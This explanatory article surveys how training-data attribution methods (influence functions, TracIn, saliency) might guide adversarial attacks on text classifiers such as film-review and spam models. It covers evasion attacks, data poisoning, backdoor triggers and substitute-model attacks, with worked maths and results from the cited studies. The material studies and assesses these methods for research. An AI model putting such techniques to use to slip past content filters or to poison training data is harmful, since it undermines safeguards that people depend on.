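# Training-data attribution for generating adversarial examples against text classifiers

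## Adversarial texts and the two places where an attacker can act

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and tools that scan comments for abuse or count how many customers liked a product. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers fitted to labelled examples during training. Small, deliberate changes to a text can make such a network assign the wrong label, and there is a lot of research on how to find those changes.

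Training-data attribution, a separate area of machine learning, estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. People mostly use it to explain predictions and find bad data. A classifier picks up many of its weaknesses from its training examples, so estimating which examples, and which words in them, shaped a prediction might show an attacker which words to change. The attacker could change them in the training examples, before the model is trained, or in a new text given to the trained model. These two attacks have different requirements, but the literature sometimes conflates them.

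### A film-review classifier

Researchers often use a public data set called Movie Reviews to train models that label one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. It has about 9,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, which are 20 words long on average. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports attacks on three models trained on this data set. One of the reviews printed in the paper ends with "the result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking".

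A network computes with numbers, so the model starts by looking up an embedding for each word, a list of often several hundred numbers that act as the word's coordinates. Words that appear in similar contexts get nearby coordinates. In Singh and colleagues' illustration, "lettuce" is close to "salad" and far from "train". Many models, including the widely used language model BERT, first split rarer words into fragments called tokens and look up an embedding for each fragment.

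The remaining layers combine the embeddings into one score per label, and the label with the higher score becomes the prediction. How they combine them depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s_+$ and $s_-$ into probabilities:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

Suppose the review about low-budget filmmaking gets a score of 1.5 for positive and −0.5 for negative. The probability of the positive label is then about 0.88.

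Training sets the parameters. For each training review $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. A probability of 0.88 on the correct label costs 0.13; if the correct label had been negative, the same scores would cost 2.13. The training procedure looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ reviews small:

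$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, using gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes when each parameter changes a little. Every training review contributes a term to the summed loss, so every review influences the trained parameters $\hat{\theta}$, usually very slightly. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model no longer uses the reviews.

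### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier's label changes while its meaning for a human reader does not. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term more loosely, as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The condition about meaning is especially important for text, because without it a good review rewritten as a bad one would count as an adversarial example even when the classifier was correct to change its label.

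Adversarial examples started with images. In 2013 researchers found that adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph could change a network's label for it without visibly changing the photograph. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introductory page of an open-source library for attacking language models, shows a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such a change. This is fairly easy with images because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts them all slightly in the direction that pushes the classifier toward a wrong label.

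An attacker has less freedom with text. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists the differences: language is discrete, meaning constrains it, and results depend heavily on how the model splits text into tokens. An attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to the embedding of "powerful", but a small step along that gradient leads to a point that matches no word, and the nearest real word may lie in a different direction. The attacker therefore has to search among actual replacements. A 20-word review with ten candidate substitutes per word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, which is why attackers put so much effort into choosing a few words to try.

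According to TextAttack's page, two texts that a reader cannot tell apart are the same text, so any edit is visible and researchers have to settle for some notion of similarity. Some attacks keep the text visually similar by introducing only a few typos, many of which a spellchecker undoes. Others preserve the meaning by replacing words with near-synonyms, usually with a second model to check that the result is grammatical and close to the original.

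That check is weaker than it sounds. One attack in Singh and colleagues' comparison altered the review quoted above by changing "powerful" to "short" (and, in the sentence before it, "portray" to "appear"). "Short" is not praise, so if the classifier no longer labels the review positive, it is hard to call that an error. In news articles, the attacks replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities, and one changed Wednesday to Thursday. Such words have nearby embeddings because writers use them in the same kinds of sentence, but they are not interchangeable. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a finding by Hou and colleagues that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Texts whose meaning changed are not adversarial examples by the definition above.

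### Before training or after it

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker must control. Their March 2025 edition is NIST's latest final version. NIST (2026) published a draft successor on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning models that take actions on a user's behalf.

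In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained. The taxonomy's term for the required capability is testing data control. With the film-review model, the attacker only has to write or edit a review and submit it, without changing the parameters or the training reviews. Evasion attacks on text are older than the work on images. By 2004, researchers had shown that they could get messages past the linear classifiers then common in spam filters.

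In a training-set attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the model trained on it makes mistakes. NIST classifies this as data poisoning. The attacker needs training data control, which is the ability to insert or modify some of the examples before training begins. An early case also involved spam filters. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues built spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Such control can be feasible because many models are trained on text that developers gather from the internet, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker with a modest budget could control a fraction of a public data set.

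The filter in that example got worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning and contrasts it with targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to fail on a few chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise. For example, an attacker might plant or edit training sentences so that the film-review model mislabels one particular review. An attacker who also controls the labels can do this easily by adding several sentences like the target with the wrong label attached. It is harder when somebody else assigns the labels, which researchers call the clean-label setting. Koh and Liang's early use of influence functions, the best-known attribution method, falls under this setting. Vassilev and colleagues add that researchers had tested nearly all the optimised clean-label methods of this type only on images, so there was little evidence of how well they worked on text.

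An evasion attacker edits the review that the model will misclassify. In a targeted training-set attack, the attacker edits other reviews, which the model trains on, and can leave the misclassified review as its author wrote it. Testing a change to the training data requires retraining the model, whereas testing an evasion attempt requires only one run of the classifier. Backdoor attacks are the exception because they require control of both the training data and the input. The attacker plants a trigger, such as an odd phrase, in some training texts and later inserts the same trigger into the input.

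### How much the attacker knows

Attackers who control an input can differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker knows none of this and can only send queries, each of which requests the victim classifier's output on one text. Vassilev and colleagues call the many cases in between gray-box, and give the example of an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data.

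An attacker's options also depend on what a query returns. Some services return scores or probabilities along with the label, so the attacker can replace one word, see the probability of "positive" fall from 0.88 to 0.71, and build on that replacement. With label-only access (NIST's "decision-based" attacks), the same query returns only "positive", and the attacker learns nothing about progress until the label changes. Because queries cost money and may attract attention, the number of queries is a standard measure of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

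An attacker without access to the victim model's parameters can also use a substitute model that they have or train themselves. With full access to the substitute, the attacker builds adversarial examples against it and then submits them to the victim. These examples often fool the victim too, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the labels.

### Counting successes

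Researchers usually report one of two figures. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into wrong ones. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. In an example on TextAttack's page, the model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack, which left 157 to attack. The attack flipped 128 of these and failed on 29. The success rate is therefore 128 out of 157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

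Accuracy under attack equals the model's original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate, so a reader who knows the original accuracy can calculate either figure when a paper reports only the other. Singh and colleagues report accuracies. Their BERT model labelled 84.24% of the Movie Reviews test sentences correctly, and three different attacks reduced this to 59.76%, 36.49% and 19.51%, giving success rates of about 29%, 57% and 77%.

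The more successful attacks needed more queries per review (about 18, 63 and 133) and changed more of the words (12%, 14% and 21%). The attack that used the fewest queries ranks words by their gradients, so it needs fewer queries to find which words to change. Both success figures include every flipped label, whether or not the review still means the same thing, so a high success rate can reflect a strong attack or a lax standard for paraphrases.

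### What training-data attribution asks

Suppose the model labels the review about low-budget filmmaking as positive, and someone wants to know why. Feature attribution might identify "powerful" and "dramatic" as the words that most influenced the decision. Training-data attribution instead aims to trace the prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes. These might include a handful of positive reviews that call other small films powerful. Some training examples will have pushed the model toward a negative label, typically negative reviews that resemble the new one.

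Most methods define a training example's influence counterfactually, as *Daunce* (2025) explains, in terms of how the model would behave if that example had been missing. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a pipeline in which someone chooses the training data, an algorithm trains a model on it, and someone evaluates the model. Attribution tries to predict the result of the evaluation directly from the choice of data. Finding that result by retraining would take some 9,000 more training runs for the film-review model, each leaving out one sentence. Attribution methods estimate it without those runs.

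Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use a photograph of a zebra to show what each kind of attribution leaves out. Feature attribution may highlight the stripes without showing whether the model learned them from other zebras or from something unrelated. Training-data attribution may identify an influential training photograph without showing which part of it mattered. Similarly, for reviews, a list of influential training sentences doesn't show which words in them mattered. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, overlooks this limitation when it groups influence functions with tools that identify the tokens that most influence a prediction. In their basic form, influence functions rank whole training examples, so identifying individual words takes a further step.

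Ordinary evasion attacks need only the model's gradients or its answers to queries. An attacker who uses attribution must be able to read the training examples, though not necessarily alter them, and most methods require the model's parameters too. *Daunce* works without gradients and was able to score examples for OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, but it still needs the examples. An attacker who has the victim's parameters but not its data, the gray-box case above, would have to find similar reviews elsewhere, train a substitute model on them, and hope it has the same weaknesses.

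## Estimating the influence of a training example

The most direct way to find out what one training review contributed is to delete it, train the model again from scratch and compare the two models. This is leave-one-out retraining. Let $z$ stand for a review together with its label, and let $f$ be the quantity that someone wants to explain, such as the probability of "positive" for the review about low-budget filmmaking. The contribution of $z$ is then

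$$f(\hat{\theta}) - f(\hat{\theta}_{-z})$$

where $\hat{\theta}_{-z}$ are the parameters that training reaches without $z$.

At ten minutes per run, the 9,000 runs for Movie Reviews would take about two months. The resulting models could be reused for any number of test reviews, but editing the training data would mean repeating all the runs. Training also usually starts from random values and takes the reviews in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. That difference can easily exceed the effect of one sentence, so a careful experimenter would have to repeat each run several times.

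### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining by borrowing a tool that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models. Instead of deleting $z$, they asked what happens if $z$ gets slightly more weight in training. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training reviews and add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on $z$:

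$$\hat{\theta}_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

This is ordinary training when $\varepsilon = 0$. If $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels $z$'s share of the average, which amounts to deleting $z$ from the training set.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat{\theta}_{\varepsilon}) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat{\theta}_{\varepsilon}) = 0$$

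Now differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The first term yields the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat{\theta})$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second term leaves only the gradient of $z$:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat{\theta}_{\varepsilon}}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z;\hat{\theta}) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat{\theta}_{\varepsilon}}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat{\theta})$$

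By the chain rule, any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the parameters then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat{\theta})$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $f$. Multiplying it by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting $z$. Koh and Liang mostly chose the loss on a test example as $f$, but the formula works equally well for a probability or an average over many texts. Papers differ in whether they flip the sign, so a positive score can mean that a training example either raised or lowered the loss.

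The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ is large when the model fits $z$ badly. The inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points, determines how far the parameters move in response. If few of those points constrain the parameters in some direction, the loss is nearly flat in that direction and one example can shift the parameters a long way. The gradient $\nabla f$ isolates the part of that movement that affects the prediction in question.

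### Four reviews that contain "best"

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is small enough to check by hand. Its only input is whether a review contains the word "best". If it does, the model predicts the positive label with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose four training reviews contain the word, three positive and one negative.

The gradient of the loss is $p-1$ for a positive review and $p$ for a negative one. Training ends where the gradients for the three positive reviews and one negative review add up to zero, so $3(p-1) + p = 0$, which gives $p = 0.75$ and $\theta = \ln 3$, about 1.10. The second derivative of the loss is $p(1-p)$ for every review, so $H = 0.1875$.

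Deleting one of the positive reviews, whose gradient is $-0.25$, changes $\theta$ by an estimated $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{0.1875} \times (-0.25) = -0.333$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p) = 0.1875$, so the estimate for $p$ falls by 0.0625 to 0.6875. Retraining on the remaining two positive reviews and one negative review gives $p = 2/3 \approx 0.667$.

The negative review has a gradient three times as large as a positive review's, at 0.75, so by the same calculation, deleting it should raise $\theta$ by 1. But the three remaining reviews are all positive, so every increase in $\theta$ lowers the loss. The loss has no minimum at any finite $\theta$, and $\theta$ grows without limit during retraining.

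| Deleted review | Estimated θ | Retrained θ | Estimated p | Retrained p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.6875 | 0.667 |
| The negative | 2.099 | infinite | 0.9375 | approaches 1 |

The derivation assumes a tiny change in weight, but each of these deletions removes a quarter of the data. With 300 positive and 100 negative reviews, deleting one positive review lowers $p$ by 0.000625 according to the formula and by 0.000627 after retraining. The formula fails again if all 100 negative reviews are deleted. The 100 estimates add up to the same increase of 1 in $\theta$, while retraining again sends $\theta$ to infinity.

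Even in a large data set, the weight of a rare word can depend heavily on a handful of reviews. If the original four reviews were part of a set of 9,000 in which no other review contained "best", the estimates would be exactly the same, provided the other words in those four reviews carry no weight. Each review would count for 1/9,000 instead of 1/4, but the Hessian would shrink by the same factor, so the two changes would cancel.

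The negative review is the most influential of the four and has the least accurate estimate. It is an outlier because the model gives its label a probability of only 0.25, which makes its loss and gradient large. Koh and Liang point out that high-loss examples gain influence in this way in logistic regression generally. Deleting them also tends to move the parameters furthest from the point where the formula evaluates the slope. A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, would keep $\theta$ finite here and bring the estimate closer to the actual effect.

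### Approximating the inverse Hessian

In the example, $H$ is one number. The smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. But the formula only requires the product of the inverse and one vector, $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$. Given $s$ for a test review, scoring each training review takes one gradient and one dot product.

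To find $s$, Koh and Liang relied on a known shortcut that multiplies the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing the matrix down. One way to use it is the conjugate gradient method, which finds $s$ as the minimum of $\frac{1}{2}s^{\top}Hs - s^{\top}\nabla f$ but goes through the whole training set at every step. A cheaper method, LiSSA, starts from $s_0 = \nabla f$ and repeats

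$$s_{j} = \nabla f + (I - H_j)\,s_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the four-review model, where all examples share the same second derivative, starting from 1 gives 1, 1.81, 2.47 and so on, reaching 5.27 after 20 steps. The exact inverse, $1/0.1875$, is 5.33. The sequence converges only if the curvature is neither negative nor too large, so users have to scale the loss.

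Neural networks often violate the first condition, because training stops at points where the loss curves downward in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. Damping makes the estimates less accurate. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the estimated effect of deleting the negative "best" review drops from 1 to 0.79.

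Language models need further shortcuts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares several. K-FAC treats the curvature of each linear layer as the product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this replaces about 350 billion entries with about 1.2 million. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among compressed gradients. Gradient similarity, the crudest option, sets the Hessian to the identity matrix and compares the training example's gradient with the test example's.

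### TracIn: adding up the steps of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which follows the actual training run instead of considering what would happen without $z$. Each step that uses $z$ slightly raises or lowers the loss on the test review $z'$, and the influence of $z$ is the net reduction over all such steps. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ over training.

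Measuring every change directly would require knowing the test review before training. For small steps, however, a product of gradients approximates the change. A step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, which lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$. On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between this approximation and the actual changes. The practical version uses only a few checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

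$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla\ell(z';\theta_{t_i})$$

TracInCP needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum. It also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining. If a data set contains two copies of an influential review, deleting either one changes little, so leave-one-out retraining gives both a low score. TracInCP scores each copy as if it were the only one.

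Pruthi and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorts Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories. For an article on the Spanish prime minister Manuel Azaña, the training examples that pushed the model hardest away from the correct label, "office holder", were all from the category "artist". They described a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. To get such a clear list, the researchers first had to filter out training examples that the model misclassified, because those have large gradients and turn up as influential for many unrelated texts. The "best" example had the same problem with outliers.

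The influence estimate depends on which checkpoints are used. If the one-weight model starts at $\theta = 0$, all four reviews initially have gradients of equal size, but by the end of training the negative review's gradient is three times as large as a positive review's. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), practitioners often use only the last checkpoint to save time, although Pruthi and colleagues warn that this can be noisy because gradients are tiny once training has levelled off. An attacker who downloads a finished model may have only the last checkpoint, since developers seldom publish intermediate ones.

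### Do the assumptions hold for deep networks?

The influence function assumes that the loss is convex (has a single lowest point), that training reached that point, and that the change in the data is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first two conditions, and Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for it closely matched leave-one-out retraining. They also tested a network that met neither condition. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86 for its 100 most influential training images, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.

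Influence estimates were less accurate in later tests on larger networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits, deleted random training images one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with the actual change. The table gives the correlations between the two changes, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

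| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the existing parameters | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For these networks, the estimates are useless for predicting the result of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to the assumptions that the loss is convex and that training has converged, which these networks violate. A large network has many equally good minima, and retraining can end in a different one from the original run. Damping also pulls the estimate toward the existing parameters, which real retraining does not do. If the original training stopped early, further training would change the model even if no image were deleted. The straight-line approximation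 and the imprecise inverse contributed at least ten times less in most networks, although the straight-line error rose sharply when the researchers deleted more examples at once.

The last column of the table shows what the estimates do track. It compares them with the result of minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(\theta, \theta^{s}; x_i\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^{s} \rVert^2$$

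where $\theta^{s}$ are the parameters of the finished model and $D$ measures how far its prediction on training input $x_i$ has moved. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the minimum is the model that results from "forgetting" $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to where they were. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. Later work on language models has taken over this reading, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026).

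How much the difference matters depends on the attack. An evasion attacker is concerned with one finished model, so an estimate that stays close to that model may be just what they need. An attacker who changes the training set needs to know the effect of real retraining, often from a different random initialization, and these estimates predict that effect poorly.

### Tests on text classifiers

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, ran an early check of influence functions on BERT. They trained it on 10,000 examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, another collection of film-review sentences, and kept 8 of its 12 layers fixed to save computation. Scoring all the training examples for one test sentence still took about ten minutes on a graphics card. For each of 50 test sentences, they deleted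 the highest-scoring 10% of the training data, retrained the model and measured its confidence in its original prediction, averaging over five random starts.

Deleting the tenth of the training examples with the most positive scores lowered confidence by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for deleting a random tenth. Deleting the tenth with the most negative scores should have raised confidence, but the 0.2-point rise was within the margin of error. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 11.6 points after the first kind of deletion and rose by 2.0 after the second, while random deletion barely changed it.

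Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions are reliable for BERT. Their results support this for large groups of top-ranked examples, but provide little evidence about individual examples because each deletion removed 1,000 sentences at once.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt even exact leave-one-out scores in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*. They placed the same 50 training sentences into five different random samples of a data set and recorded whether each sentence helped or hurt a BERT classifier's test accuracy. On Movie Reviews with 1,000 training sentences, all 50 switched between helping and hurting at least once. If the results were random, about 94% would switch, since five coin tosses all match only one time in sixteen. One of the 50 sentences was "seriously, rent the Disney version", labelled negative.

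Accuracy is a coarse measure that one sentence rarely changes, so the scores may be more stable when they measure the effect on a single prediction. Still, a sentence that looks harmful in a substitute model's training data may well look helpful in the victim's. Wang and colleagues instead recommend the Shapley value, which averages a sentence's contribution over training subsets of every size. In the same test, their fast approximation of it changed sign for 28% of the sentences.

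They also used the scores to choose training data, and influence functions did badly. Training BERT on the 2% of Movie Reviews with the highest influence scores raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over the model without this training, while training on a random 2% raised it by 19.7 points. High-scoring examples may be outliers or near-duplicates that make a poor training set together, so this result doesn't directly test the individual scores, but it is a reason for caution when acting on the highest-scoring examples.

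### Newer evidence on predicting the effect of retraining

Some of the apparent failure is due to random variation in training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) repeated leave-one-out retraining of a small network with many random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero for single runs but clearly visible after averaging over many seeds. Deleting one example therefore has a predictable effect on average, but a single retraining run mostly shows noise.

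*MAGIC* removes the noise by fixing the seed and differentiating through the whole training run. This produces a metagradient, the rate at which the final prediction changes as the weight of each example changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions about deleted data as nearly perfect. The errors of other derivative-based estimates therefore come more from taking the derivative only at the end of training than from using a derivative at all. *MAGIC* requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire training process for every test text. An attacker would also need the complete training recipe, including the order of the examples, and most victims would keep that private or use a new seed the next time they train.

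Estimates that need less computation remain unreliable for large models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them while training four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. They estimated each training example's influence on the models' tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Then they deleted the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were unstable, were not reliably larger than those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weights by other amounts did not help.

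By contrast, rewriting the answers in the selected examples shifted the behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in random examples. The ranking was evidently useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though the estimates failed to predict the effect of reweighting them.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a less demanding test of whether highly ranked examples are related to the behaviour they supposedly explain. They trained small language models on a full text collection and on a version without a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test sentences that the model trained on the full collection got right and the other model got wrong, so that the ability plausibly came from the removed text. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from that text.

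The share of matches among the top ten sentences varied widely. It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the boy. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. However, BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best method on one other construction. These figures also come from a favourable setting, in which the researchers subtracted the scores for a matching incorrect sentence, because the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives.

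### Agreement between methods

If different methods picked out the same examples, an attacker could use the one that needs the least compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Four of the methods use gradients, with or without a Hessian. The other eight compare texts by the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

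Methods that use the same kind of information represented the training texts similarly, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement across the four groups of methods was low, and rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. This pattern held across models of different sizes and makers. A list of texts with similar embeddings is therefore a poor substitute for a list of texts with similar gradients.

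Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher. Within a group, accuracy often exceeded 75%, even for pairs of methods whose full rankings barely correlated, such as plain gradients and gradients adjusted by the inverse Hessian. They conclude that one method might substitute for another in some tasks. This conclusion needs some caution because their procedure fits a separate weight for each test text, and the weight can be negative. Two methods that rank texts in opposite orders would therefore predict each other's rankings well, but an attacker who swapped one for the other would pick the wrong examples.

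The comparison covers only text generation, and Schoenegger and Roth note that simpler classification tasks may behave differently. They cite an older study of BERT by Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), which reported considerably higher rank correlations. Some gradient methods in that study agreed closely with Hessian-based methods, which require more computation, while embedding similarity agreed with them only modestly. Leaving out the Hessian may therefore change the ranking less for a film-review classifier than for a large language model, though two methods that agree can both mispredict the effect of retraining.

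## From influential examples to sensitive words

People struggle to pick out the words that mattered from a list of influential training reviews, as Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) found in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They altered film reviews so that certain harmless words gave away the label, trained a classifier on them, and asked nine graduate students to identify the words it relied on. When shown whole influential training reviews, the students were right 3.7% of the time. Highlighting the important words in the misclassified reviews raised this to 31.6%, and highlighting words inside the influential training reviews raised it to 47.0%.

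### Three measures of a word's importance

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) examines a review that a classifier wrongly labelled positive. The reviewer wrote that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to lower one's expectations. "Best" had the highest saliency score for the positive label. The saliency score of a word in the text being classified is the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the word's embedding, summed into one number. It measures the effect of a very small shift in that embedding.

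They then traced the saliency of "best" back to training reviews that use the word as praise, such as "a terrific b movie – in fact, the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection". A training word's contribution is the part of a training example's influence that depends on that word.

An evasion attacker needs to know a word's sensitivity, meaning how easily the predicted label or probability changes when someone replaces the word. The other two measures don't determine this. Replacing "best" with "only" might turn the label negative, or "hope" and "enjoying" might keep it positive. Meng and colleagues did not report trying this replacement.

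A classifier's sensitivity to a word also depends on what replaces the word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as 6/10. Removing the rating changed the classifier's label for 9% of the reviews, while replacing it with the opposite rating (1 with 9, for example) changed the label for 34%. In nearly all of these reviews, some methods for tracing influence to training words ranked a rating among the top five words, but an attacker who only deleted the rating would usually have failed.

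Part of a model's sensitivity comes from its architecture. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) compares simplified versions of fully connected layers and of the attention layers that models like BERT use to combine information from different words. Changing one word can substantially alter an attention layer's output, however long the text is, but has a negligible effect on a fully connected layer's output. A model needs some of this sensitivity because one word can change the meaning of a sentence, as in "I love her much" and "I love her smile".

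### Saliency as a gradient

Let $S(E)$ be the predicted probability of a label, where $E$ contains the embeddings of all the words in the text, and let $e$ be the embedding of one of those words. The saliency gradient and the saliency score are

$$w = \nabla_e S(E), \qquad s = \sum_j w_j$$

A small shift $\Delta e$ changes the probability by about $w^{\top}\Delta e$. The score $s$ is therefore the rate of change when every coordinate of the embedding rises by the same amount, but real replacements have no particular tendency to shift the embedding in that direction. Positive and negative coordinates of $w$ can also cancel. If $w = (0.3, -0.3)$, the score is 0, although a shift of $(0.1, -0.1)$ would raise the probability by about 0.06.

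The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two common alternatives to the plain sum, the length of $w$ and the product of $w$ and the embedding. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the length "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the product. Their "sensitivity" is still based on a gradient, so it differs from the effect of actually replacing a word.

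Removing a word and rerunning the model measures the word's importance more directly, but requires one extra run per word. Bastings and Filippova warn that the gap can itself distort the model's output, because the damaged text is unlike the training data. A word's importance also depends on which other words are present. In an example the review reproduces, researchers repeatedly deleted the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The word "advertisement" was the most important in the first two steps and the least important in the third. An attacker who changes several words would therefore benefit from recomputing the scores after each change.

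The model with four training reviews shows what a saliency score can miss. Treat its input as a one-dimensional embedding $e$, equal to 1 if the review contains "best" and 0 otherwise, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta e})$ (the $e$ raised to a power is the usual constant). The saliency of "best" is then

$$\frac{dp}{de} = \theta\,p(1-p) = 1.10 \times 0.1875 \approx 0.206$$

Deleting "best" lowers $p$ from 0.75 to 0.5, a drop of 0.25. The saliency score predicts a drop of 0.206 because it treats the slope as constant. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from a blank input to the actual word, gives exactly 0.25 here.

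### Tracing saliency to training examples

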